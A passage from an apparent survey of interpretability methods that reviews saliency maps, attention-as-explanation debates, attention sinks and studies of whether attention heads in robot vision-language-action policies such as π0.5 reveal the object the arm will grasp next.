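A brightly coloured object may stand out on a saliency map whatever the network has learned. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) saw this in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, when they compared agents' saliency with human gaze in six Atari games. They mapped the agents' saliency with the blurring method and estimated human gaze with a model trained on expert players' eye movements. The average correlation between the two maps was 0.32 for trained networks and 0.17 for untrained ones. About half of that modest agreement was present before training.

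In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and checked whether the map changed. For the simple function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so new weights must give a new map. A method whose map hardly changes cannot be showing what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts their second test, which compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, and reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to the model and its training data.

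When a saliency method produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one, the cause may be the test images as much as the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing several objects and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network needed, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, trained and random networks may both highlight it. For a robot, the comparison is therefore more informative in scenes with several objects within reach. If maps from a randomised policy highlight a mug as often as maps from the real policy do, the mug is probably just conspicuous.

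Guo and colleagues also examined agents' maps in 100 frames per game from moments before the agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze in these frames than in normal play. In one frame, the map covered both Pac-Man and a ghost, as a person's gaze would, but the agent then ran into the ghost. A map can therefore highlight the right objects without showing that the agent is about to respond to them wrongly.

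In late-game scenes that the agents had never reached, the maps' agreement with human gaze dropped significantly in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. In one Montezuma frame, the map highlighted a familiar ladder but missed a new enemy that a person would have looked at. The agent could well have been ignoring the enemy, in which case the map was accurate. Even so, in unfamiliar scenes a map may leave out the object that matters most to what happens next.

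### Averaging maps over many frames

More recent work gets better results by relying less on any single map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the saliency on each object, averages it over a fixed set of frames, and tracks the resulting profile through training. It mainly uses a method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, and it repeats the main results with three other saliency methods.

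In Breakout, agents trained with two related algorithms ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while agents trained with two others had about 20%. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the first group's scores fell almost to zero at points in training, and the second group's hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect on any of them. The averaged saliency maps therefore matched the effects of the colour changes in the kind of follow-up test that Atrey and colleagues had found missing.

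In a second experiment, saliency came closer to predicting a target. Beylier and colleagues made two versions of Pong, each with two balls. In one, the second ball was a distraction that earned nothing, and in the other, hitting it earned a reward. They gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could play either ball but not both. The agents mostly played the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents sometimes played the worthless ball, which was consistent with the attention they still paid to it.

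However, the profile was averaged over stored frames, so it shows which ball an agent tends to prefer, not which one it will play on a particular trial. Someone could learn the same preference by watching a few games, so the profile has only matched a guess based on habit, like the one in the earlier example with 100 episodes.

Beylier and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a screen. Agents trained with the buttons in fixed positions paid less attention to the image of the buttons than agents trained with buttons that moved around. An agent that knows where a button is can press it using its sense of the arm's position, just as the tea maker could lift the teapot lid without looking. The next target may then be one of the dimmer areas on the map.

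### The dispute over attention in language models

While these arguments about games went on, language researchers were arguing about attention weights. They mostly studied small text classifiers, which read a passage with a recurrent network, take an attention-weighted average of the words and give a label such as "positive review". People often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for the label.

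Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should give a different prediction. They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven binary classification tasks, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. They then looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and usually found them. In one film review, most of the attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave the same firmly negative prediction, even though "was" is not a plausible reason for it.

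Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. In one set of models, which attended to whole sentences, the answer stayed the same in 86% to 91% of cases, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Removing the sentence with the most attention still changed the answer far more often than removing a random one. They also removed items one at a time until the answer changed. This usually took fewer removals when they started with the items that had the largest gradients than when they started with those that had the most attention. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

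Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the model had only one number to predict, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

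"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. One sets all the attention weights to the same value. This hardly affected accuracy on two news datasets, so the models didn't need attention there and those datasets couldn't help settle the question. Another trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. A third trains an adversary, a full network that tries to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The adversary succeeded to a considerable extent, so Jain and Wallace were right that alternative attention patterns exist, though the adversary's were less extreme than the ones they had constructed.

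In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights from various sources to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
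|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide in three of the four tasks and practically tied in the fourth. The adversarial model's weights were usually much worse, although that model had classified the texts well. Ordinary attention therefore carried real information about which words matter, even if the network could have performed well with other weights.

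Both sides' results are consistent with the view that more attention usually means more influence, but not reliably enough to identify the reason for a single decision. Attention was a better guide in simpler models that did not mix information between words before the attention step. In those models, Jain and Wallace's correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81, and Serrano and Smith found attention to be about as good a guide as gradients. When a model does mix information first, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on that position may reflect those words too.

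Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the dispute was mostly about these small classifiers, which have a single attention step, and not about transformers. This limits how far the numbers apply to transformers. Mixing is probably a worse problem in transformers, though, because they mix tokens again in every layer. By a late layer of a robot policy, the token for a patch showing a mug may hold information about the whole table. Bastings and Filippova also describe a way to train a model to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them, so low attention to an input doesn't show that the model is ignoring it.

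### Attention sinks

Transformers have a further problem that did not show up in the small classifiers. Some tokens, called *attention sinks*, attract a lot of attention although they carry hardly any relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by this mismatch between attention and contribution. The sink is often the first token of the text in language models and a patch of background in image models.

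Engineers discovered attention sinks when they tried to save memory by discarding the oldest part of a long text from a language model's context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that the model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped, and that keeping just four of them fixed the problem. Those tokens had almost no meaning of their own. One explanation is that the softmax forces every head to distribute 100% of its attention, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts it somewhere harmless. Another is that the model uses the sink to store information that it retrieves later.

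*Contribution Weights* (2026) suggests a third role for sinks, which is to cancel the contributions that can add up when a head gives small weights to many unimportant tokens. If a hundred patches each push the output by 0.004 in the same direction, the total push is 0.4, and a sink that pushes by 0.4 in the opposite direction cancels it. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, head outputs that had been close to zero began to drift toward the ordinary tokens. A sink may therefore be useful without carrying any information about the object under discussion.

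Models that combine images and text have sinks as well. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews evidence that some sinks fall on image patches with little information, and that a sink may hold a summary of the whole scene. The brightest patch in a robot's attention map could therefore be a bare piece of table. *RefAM* (2025), which uses attention from the words of a phrase to find the object the phrase describes, found that sinks among the words were mostly filler words such as "the". These filler words spread their attention almost evenly over the picture, with 89% of it on the background. Measurements of name attention for "the mug" should therefore leave out "the".

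Sinks can also distort comparisons over time. In an invented example, a head first gives 70% of its attention to a sink, 20% to a mug and 10% to a bowl. A second later, it gives 40% to the sink and 30% each to the mug and bowl. The mug's weight has risen by half, which could look like growing interest in the mug, but the bowl's weight is now equal to it. Comparing the objects only with each other avoids this mistake.

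Removing sinks from the network itself is harder. Some newer models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, and others have a built-in parameter that absorbs spare attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still attract a lot of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter. It also warns against discarding every suspected sink, because punctuation marks may act as sinks while also gathering real information from the words before them.

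### Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

What a token contributes also depends on the value vector that its attention weight multiplies. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector,

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the layer has transformed it. The following toy example, with invented numbers, has two image patches.

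| Patch | Attention weight | Length of vector | Weighted length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Mug | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 85% |

The mug gets a tenth of the attention but accounts for about 85% of the summed contribution size. An ordinary heat map would still be brightest on the table.

This correction works best when sinks have very short value vectors, but they don't always. In *RefAM*, the sinks' value vectors had an average length of 95.5, only about a quarter shorter than the 126.3 average for content words. A sink with a vector of that length and ten times the usual attention would still have about seven and a half times the usual weighted length, so the corrected map would rank it far too high.

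A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction. In the toy example, if the two vectors point in opposite directions, the table's vector cancels part of the mug's, and the output has a length of 0.41 instead of 0.59. Like the plain weight, the corrected weight doesn't show what later layers do with the output.

### Why a poor explanation can still predict the next target

A map can predict a choice without having helped to cause it. If a researcher makes one head's attention weights uniform and the robot arm still makes the same choices, that head's map explains them poorly, but it may still point to the right object. A map can also explain a movement well but predict the wrong target. For example, it may correctly show that a robot is relying on the position of a vase when the robot is using that information to avoid the vase.

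Some of the criticisms therefore matter less for prediction than for explanation. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are no obstacle to prediction, because the readout uses the weights that the deployed network actually produces. Mixing between tokens is a problem only if it moves the brightest part of the map away from the object the agent then chooses. An attention sink that always falls on the same patch is easy to exclude. The variation between training runs that Wiegreffe and Pinter measured is a bigger problem, because a readout that works for one policy may need testing again after retraining.

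The Breakout result should worry anyone hoping to use saliency as a warning signal. Before Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, high saliency on the tunnel would have seemed a reliable sign that the agent would send the ball there.

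## Can attention heads in a robot policy pick out the object it is about to grasp?

Averaging attention over every head can give a blurred map even when a few heads attend quite reliably to particular objects. The strongest evidence that such a head can reveal a robot's next target comes from KNOWS, a safety filter for π0.5 in which Park and colleagues use a single head. Researchers had already found similar heads in vision-language models, which vision-language-action models (VLAs) are built on.

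### Localisation heads in vision-language models

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads that could find an object from a description such as "third from right". They measured attention from the last token of the description to the image patches, because by that point the model has processed the whole description. The average attention over all heads was sparse and noisy, so they ran 1,000 images through each model to see whether some heads located the object better.

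They first discarded heads that gave the image little attention. They then looked for heads with compact maps, using a measure called *spatial entropy*:

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

To compute the entropy, one marks every patch with above-average attention and groups touching patches into clusters. P(Cᵢ) is the share of marked patches that belong to cluster i. A single cluster gives an entropy of 0, two equal clusters give 0.69, and many small clusters give more. Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each picture and ranked all the heads by how often they made the list.

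This procedure never uses the object's true position, yet the three top-ranked heads locate it very well. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, a box drawn from their combined map was around the right object in 87.2% of cases on a standard set of photographs. Shikra-13B, a comparable model trained to locate objects, scored 87.8%. When Kang and colleagues instead chose the best heads separately for each picture, accuracy fell to 67.4%, because a compact bright patch can be on the wrong thing, whereas heads that are compact across many pictures follow the text.

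These *localisation heads* find the object that the text describes. A vision-language model that only answers questions has no next target, so this shows that one head can locate a named object, but not that a head can reveal what a robot will do. KNOWS comes closer to that by using action attention, which is the attention from the tokens that produce the movement.

### How KNOWS names a target

Park and colleagues chose the head by how much it attended to the object the task called for over four episodes. During these runs, a filter with access to the simulator's true object positions kept the arm from hitting anything, so that crashes would not distort the scores. Only a few heads scored well. Park and colleagues used the best one, head 3 in layer 12, in all their main tests, including kinds of task not among the four episodes. The signal was stronger in the fixed camera's image than in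 the wrist camera's, possibly because the target is often out of the wrist camera's view until the hand gets close.

Policies like π0.5 normally run on software that never stores the attention weights, so KNOWS recalculates them for this one head, applying the softmax only to patches of the fixed camera's image. If a mug patch receives 3% of the head's attention, a tray patch 1% and tokens outside the image the rest, the recalculated weights are 75% for the mug and 25% for the tray. Attention sinks among the text tokens therefore do not affect the comparison between patches, but a sink in the image still would.

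KNOWS then adds up the attention that falls on each object. For object i at time t, the attention mass is

mᵢ,ₜ = Σ Aₜ(r, c) · cᵢ(r, c)

where Aₜ(r, c) is the attention to the patch in row r and column c, and cᵢ(r, c) is the fraction of that patch that the object covers. A patch with a weight of 0.10 that is half covered by a mug adds 0.05 to the mug's total.

A single frame is noisy, and a large object collects attention just by covering more patches. KNOWS therefore adds up the attention over the last K frames and divides it by the object's visible area over the same frames:

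dᵢ = Σ mᵢ,ₜ ÷ Σ αᵢ,ₜ

where αᵢ,ₜ is the area in pixels. Suppose a mug has an attention mass of 0.30 over 400 pixels and a tray has 0.50 over 2,000 pixels. The mug's density is 0.00075 per pixel and the tray's is 0.00025, so the mug wins even though the tray has more attention in total. KNOWS names the mug as the target only if its lead, here 0.0005, reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it names no target and treats every object as an obstacle.

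Both corrections have drawbacks. Dividing by area favors small objects, so a bottle cap with a stray 0.05 of attention over 50 pixels would have a density of 0.001 and rank above the mug. Summing over frames delays the response to a change of plan. If attention moved entirely from one object to another of the same size, the new object would rank first only after half the window had passed. Park and colleagues set the window and the threshold by trial and error but do not report the values.

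With the target named, the filter represents the hand and every other object as ellipsoids and estimates the gap h between the hand and each obstacle. It then requires

h(t + 1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2 and the gap is 10 centimetres, the next step must leave at least 8. The hand can therefore approach an obstacle quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near. Among the movements that meet this condition for every obstacle, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted, and it stops the arm if there are none. It protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit things.

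Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 for π0.5 to compute a sequence of movements. Working out which object the attention falls on takes another 9.4 milliseconds. With object detection and the safety calculation, the total is 49.3 milliseconds, just inside the 50 available at 20 control steps per second. Because π0.5 computes eight steps at a time, it produces a new attention map only about every 0.4 seconds, though KNOWS updates object positions at every step.

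### Collisions with still and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles from *VLSA* (2025). Each of its four suites had one obstacle, either near the target or in the arm's path. Park and colleagues added a third condition, in which obstacles move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. They ran 50 episodes of each task and compared KNOWS with a fixed filter, which took the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without touching an obstacle.

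| Suite | Obstacle | Collisions, fixed filter | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe success, fixed filter | Safe success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Near target | 26% | 32.5% | 61% | 53% |
| Spatial | In path | 34.5% | 27% | 63.5% | 70% |
| Spatial | Moving | 62% | 29% | 34% | 54.5% |
| Object | Near target | 4% | 6.5% | 73% | 70.5% |
| Object | In path | 11% | 17.5% | 80% | 69% |
| Object | Moving | 50% | 14% | 40% | 70.5% |
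| Goal | Near target | 9% | 10% | 82% | 81% |
| Goal | In path | 36% | 41% | 36.5% | 52% |
| Goal | Moving | 90.5% | 30.5% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | Near target | 32% | 45.5% | 36.5% | 35% |
| Long | In path | 14% | 39.5% | 42.5% | 24% |
| Long | Moving | 80.5% | 34% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

Without a filter, the robot hit an obstacle in 48.5% to 95% of episodes, so both filters usually helped a lot. With moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced the average collision rate from 71% under the fixed filter to 27%, and raised the safe success rate from 25.5% to 56%.

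With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had more collisions than the fixed filter in seven of the eight conditions and a lower rate of safe success in six. Most of the gaps were small, but in the Long suite with an obstacle in the path, KNOWS had nearly three times as many collisions. This may be partly because the Long tasks have more than one stage, so the target changes along the way.

Unlike the fixed filter, KNOWS tracks objects as they move and uses attention to decide which one is the target. The large gains appeared only when the obstacles moved, which suggests that most of the benefit came from tracking. Park and colleagues did not compare KNOWS with a filter that tracks objects equally well but takes the target from the instruction, a comparison that would test the attention head more fairly.

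With KNOWS running and obstacles moving, π0.5 completed 78.5% of the Object tasks and 86% of the Goal tasks. These success rates show that the head often found the right object, because if KNOWS had picked out the wrong one, the filter would have treated the real target as an obstacle and kept the hand away from it. But the filter mainly restricts the hand when it is close to something. A head that identified the target only in the last few centimetres, when an onlooker could also see where the hand was going, might have done nearly as well.

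### Early attention and later success

Park and colleagues also recorded the head's attention in 80 Long episodes without using it to control the arm. The robot completed the task in 44 and failed in 36. They measured the density of attention on the object the task called for at each stage, and tested how well this density separated successes from failures.

Over whole episodes, the AUROC was 0.70. It rose to 0.89 when the analysis covered only the time before the robot picked up the first object, or the first third of the episode if that was shorter. In the same early period, total attention on the object, without dividing by area, gave 0.93. Attention on the place where the object would later go gave only 0.55, so the head was not just more focused in general when things were going well. With 80 episodes, a standard approximation gives 95% margins of about ±0.07 for the 0.89 and ±0.13 for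 the 0.55, so the difference between them is unlikely to be luck.

This is good evidence that the head's attention is related to what the robot does later, but it concerns whether the robot succeeds, not which object it chooses. In a failed episode, the arm might have gone for the wrong object, dropped the right one, or run out of time. The analysis also pools episodes, so if some tasks were harder and also had objects that drew less attention, early attention would predict failure partly by indicating which task the robot was doing.

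### Attention on the gripper, the arm and the object

Attention in the rest of the policy is much less focused. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured where action attention fell in π0.5 and OpenVLA during ten long simulated tasks, without singling out one head as Park and colleagues did. The table gives each region's share of attention over whole episodes and how often the patch with the most attention lay in that region. "Task objects" are the objects involved in either of an episode's two subtasks, regardless of which subtask the robot was working on at the time.

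| Region | π0.5, share | π0.5, top patch | OpenVLA, share | OpenVLA, top patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 18% | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Rest of the arm | 19% | 5% | 26% | 33% |
| Task objects | 26% | 42% | 25% | 36% |

The OpenVLA percentages for the top patch add up to more than 100%, so some patches must have counted towards more than one region. In π0.5, the top patch was on a task object only 42% of the time and outside all three regions 37% of the time. Taking the top patch as the next target would therefore be unreliable, and in OpenVLA it would most often be the robot's own gripper.

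KNOWS avoids some of this problem by comparing only the objects with each other and ignoring the robot. But late in a reach, when the gripper overlaps the target in the image, attention to the gripper may still be counted as attention to the object beneath it. The readout would then reflect where the gripper already is.

Attention did follow the stages of a task, moving from the stove to the pot in "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it". Shi and colleagues also compared the policies before and after *fine-tuning*, the extra training that adapts a general policy to particular tasks. Attention was diffuse or on the background before fine-tuning, and on the robot and the objects it was handling afterwards. They show this change with example heat maps rather than measurements like those in the table. In the π0.5 example, the policy failed the task before fine-tuning and completed it afterwards.

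How well attention reveals the target also depends on the camera and layer. Shi and colleagues found that the action tokens in π0.5 directed about 19% of their attention to the wrist camera and 9% to the fixed camera, with much of the rest going to an attention sink at the start of the text. Yet Park and colleagues found that the fixed camera gave the clearer signal of the target, so the camera that receives more attention is not necessarily the better guide. Both groups found the strongest signals fairly late in the network. Average attention to the task's object was highest in layer 12, and the link between images and actions was strongest in layer 14 of 18.

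### Training a head to attend to the object

In *GuidedVLA*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that action attention was even more diffuse in π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Some heads occasionally attended to relevant regions, but these heads varied from scene to scene. On average, 26.5% of the attention fell on the object and the gripper. In a stricter test of the object region alone, 8.1% of the attention fell there, and the patch with the most attention was on the object only 2.2% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with Shi and colleagues', partly because the policies differ and Jia and colleagues appear to count attention to text tokens in the total.

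Instead of searching for a good head, Jia and colleagues trained one. They added extra heads to the part of π0 that produces movements, and penalised some of them by

−log m

where m is the share of their attention on the object to be grasped or the place to put it, depending on the stage. A share of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and a share of 0.8 gives 0.22. Vision models outlined the relevant object in each training video, and people checked the outlines. After this training, 84.0% of the attention in the stricter test fell on the object, and the top patch was on it 84.7% of the time.

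The extra object head also raised the robot's success rate from 68.2% to 73.4% over a large set of simulated tests with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions. It made almost no difference when the researchers varied the wording of the instruction, where the rates were 63.1% and 63.5%.

Jia and colleagues also trained versions of the policy to keep a set share of the object head's attention on the object. On tests with changed layouts, the version held at 25% succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the version held at 100% succeeded 77.4% of the time (the paper also gives this last figure as 74.6%). But the original π0 succeeded in 69.6% of these tests with an average share of only 26.5%. The share of attention on the object is therefore an incomplete guide to how well a policy can find and grasp it.

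A trained head is easier to read than one found by searching, but the policy can still choose an object without relying on the trained heads, because they add their output to that of the original heads rather than replacing them. GazeVLA's gaze point has the same weakness. The 84.7% also measures agreement with the outlined object, not with the object the arm went on to grasp.

### The arm's choice or the instructed object?

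All these studies define the correct object by the task. Kang and colleagues used the object in the description, Park and colleagues used the object needed at the current stage, Shi and colleagues used the objects involved in the subtasks, and Jia and colleagues used the object outlined in a demonstration. When a robot follows its instructions, the instructed object is also the one it grasps, so these labels cannot be used to distinguish a head that tracks what the robot is about to grasp from one that finds the instructed object.

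Park and colleagues say that their head locates the object "the policy is acting towards", but after the 80-episode analysis they call it "semantically specific to the commanded object". They do not report, in the main results or the appendix, how often the arm then grasped the object that KNOWS identified. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the head predicts the grasped object better than the instruction does, or better than guessing the nearest object.

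The same difficulty affects probes. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a small probe that predicts the intended grasp target from a frozen policy's activations. The probe was trained on successful episodes, in which the instructed object and the grasped object would normally be the same, so it could have learned to predict either one.

The 80 episodes are slight evidence that the head's attention reflects more than which object the instruction names. If the head always attended to the instructed object, it would do so equally in successes and failures, and early attention could not have separated them so well. But the object may have been hidden or hard to recognise in some episodes, which would make a head that only locates the instructed object less likely to attend to it and the arm less likely to grasp it. Distinguishing these explanations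 would require knowing where the head attended in the failed episodes and whether the arm then went to the same place.

The difference matters most when a robot doesn't follow its instruction, such as when it is told to pick up a mug but reaches for a bowl. If the attention head tracks the arm's choice, KNOWS will identify the bowl as the target and let the arm take it. If the head tracks the instruction, KNOWS will identify the mug as the target and treat the bowl as an obstacle. That could be better for a safety filter, since it would keep the arm away from the wrong object. But the head would be wrong as a readout of the next target, and anyone relying on it would expect the robot to pick up the mug.

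## Do the readouts still work when objects move or instructions change?

Researchers use *conflict tests* to distinguish a readout of the arm's choice from a readout of the instruction. In these tests, the instructed object, the familiar place and the visually obvious object no longer coincide. The most accurate readouts of the instruction predicted poorly where the arm went in these tests.

### Two ways to create a conflict

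Most of the tests start from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. In its Object suite, an arm must pick one grocery item out of several and put it in a basket. In the training demonstrations, each item stands in a fixed spot whenever it is the one to pick up. This spot is its *training place*.

One way to create a conflict is to move the requested object. LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tests, does this by swapping the positions of that object and another one while keeping the instruction. The other way is to keep the scene and request a different object. A policy might then go wrong through a *scene shortcut*, repeating the scene's usual task, or through an *instruction shortcut*, going to where the named object stood in training. The table shows where each shortcut would lead in a scene whose usual task is to pick up the milk.

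| Change | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Finding the object by sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milk moves | Milk's old place | Milk's old place | Milk's new place |
| The instruction requests orange juice | Milk | Where the juice stood in its own training scenes | Orange juice |

Moving the object shows whether a policy finds it by sight, but only a new request can distinguish the two shortcuts.

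Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain why training allows both. They use the conditional entropy H(T | x), which measures how much uncertainty about the task T remains once x is known. In most of LIBERO's training data,

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

where ℓ is the instruction and s is the scene. Either one is nearly enough to identify the task, so a policy can do well in training without combining them. The exception is the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene.

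The effect of removing the instruction fits this account. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 only the camera images. It still completed between 57% and 72% of the tasks in three of the four suites, but only 10% in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

### Where the arms went

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on five Object tasks with six VLAs, recording where the gripper first closed. For the new requests, they chose cases in which the scene's usual location, the requested object's training location and its current location all differed. The table's percentages are based on 100 or 200 episodes for each policy and test.

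| Policy | Object moved: closed at old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
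| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

When the object moved, five policies returned to its old place in 796 of 800 episodes, and their grippers never closed on the object. The sixth, π0.5, reached it in 42 of 200 episodes. When the request changed, three policies mostly took the scene shortcut and the three π policies mostly took the instruction shortcut. Across all six, the gripper closed on the newly requested object in 2 of 1,000 episodes.

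Fang and colleagues found a similar bias towards familiar objects in LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of 50 new but feasible tasks for LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of trials and the scene's usual target in 66%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 5% and 84%. When the researchers removed the usual target from one group of scenes, three policies touched the requested object in 64% of trials on average, up from 39%.

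The same group tested a real arm with three identical white cups. They gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. The arm then touched the requested cup in only two of ten trials for the left cup and three of ten for the right.

A fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code could make such failures look worse than they are. In tests with a changed instruction, the code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task, so a policy could follow its instruction and still be scored as failing. Chen and colleagues corrected this and still found large drops. In the Object suite, π0.5 completed 98.6% of ordinary tasks and 99.0% with reworded instructions, but 18.2% when objects swapped places and 11.0% when the instruction was for a different task. A scripted controller that knew the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 tasks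 with these new instructions, so most of them were feasible.

Chen and colleagues also had people label what π0.5 did in 381 episodes with altered scenes or instructions. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27% of them. It followed the original task in 52%, followed another task from its training in 15%, combined parts of familiar tasks in about 1%, and made no coherent movement in 4%. Most failures therefore had a clear next target that a good readout could have identified.

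### Name attention found the object, but the arm went elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues measured how much name attention fell on the requested object's patches, compared with the average patch in the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's name attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, name attention on the requested object averaged 6.4 times the image average. When the instruction named something else in the scene, attention on the same patches fell to 1.3 times the average, so the objects' conspicuousness alone doesn't explain the high attention.

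The other policies tested did not do this. Their averages ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 times the image average, and most were about as high when the instruction named a different object. The π policies came to differ during their general robot training, before they were trained on LIBERO. All three build on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose name attention also follows moved objects. π0.5 kept this ability through the general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

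Name attention fails badly here as a readout of π0.5's next target. It picks out the moved object, but the arm reached that object in only 21% of episodes. It did no better when the request changed. Attention was 4.5 times the image average on the requested object, 2.3 times on whatever stood at that object's training place, and 1.0 times at the scene's usual place. If that ranking held in every episode, choosing the object with the most attention would have correctly predicted the arm's target in 2 of 200 episodes.

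A model can also reach an object when its name attention is weak. In another test, π0-FAST reached 80% of objects that had moved by less than 20 centimetres, although its name attention did not reliably follow moved objects. These attention figures are medians or averages over many scenes, so they don't show whether π0.5's name attention was stronger in the 42 episodes where the arm reached the object.

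### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Name attention could follow the object without affecting the arm, or it could be part of a process that affects the arm less than another influence does. To find out, Zhang and colleagues blocked the two routes by which the instruction reaches π0.5's action tokens. In the *grounding pathway*, image patches attend to the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to those patches. In the *direct pathway*, the action tokens attend to the instruction itself. They blocked a route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and head, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

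They also counted reaches more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was at a position used in training for other tasks, so the arm could have reached it through a shortcut. They excluded reaches in those two tasks and counted 29 in a rerun of the 200 episodes.

| Blocked pathway | Reached the moved object (strict count) | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
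| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Completed tasks outnumber reaches when the direct pathway is blocked because the completions include the two tasks that the strict count leaves out.

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 does use visual input to find the object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the old place, so the direct pathway was sending the arm back there. A repeat with 250 episodes gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches with nothing blocked, 0 with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

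In familiar scenes, both pathways guide π0.5 to the same place. It still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway blocked. Someone who tested only familiar scenes would conclude that the direct pathway hardly matters.

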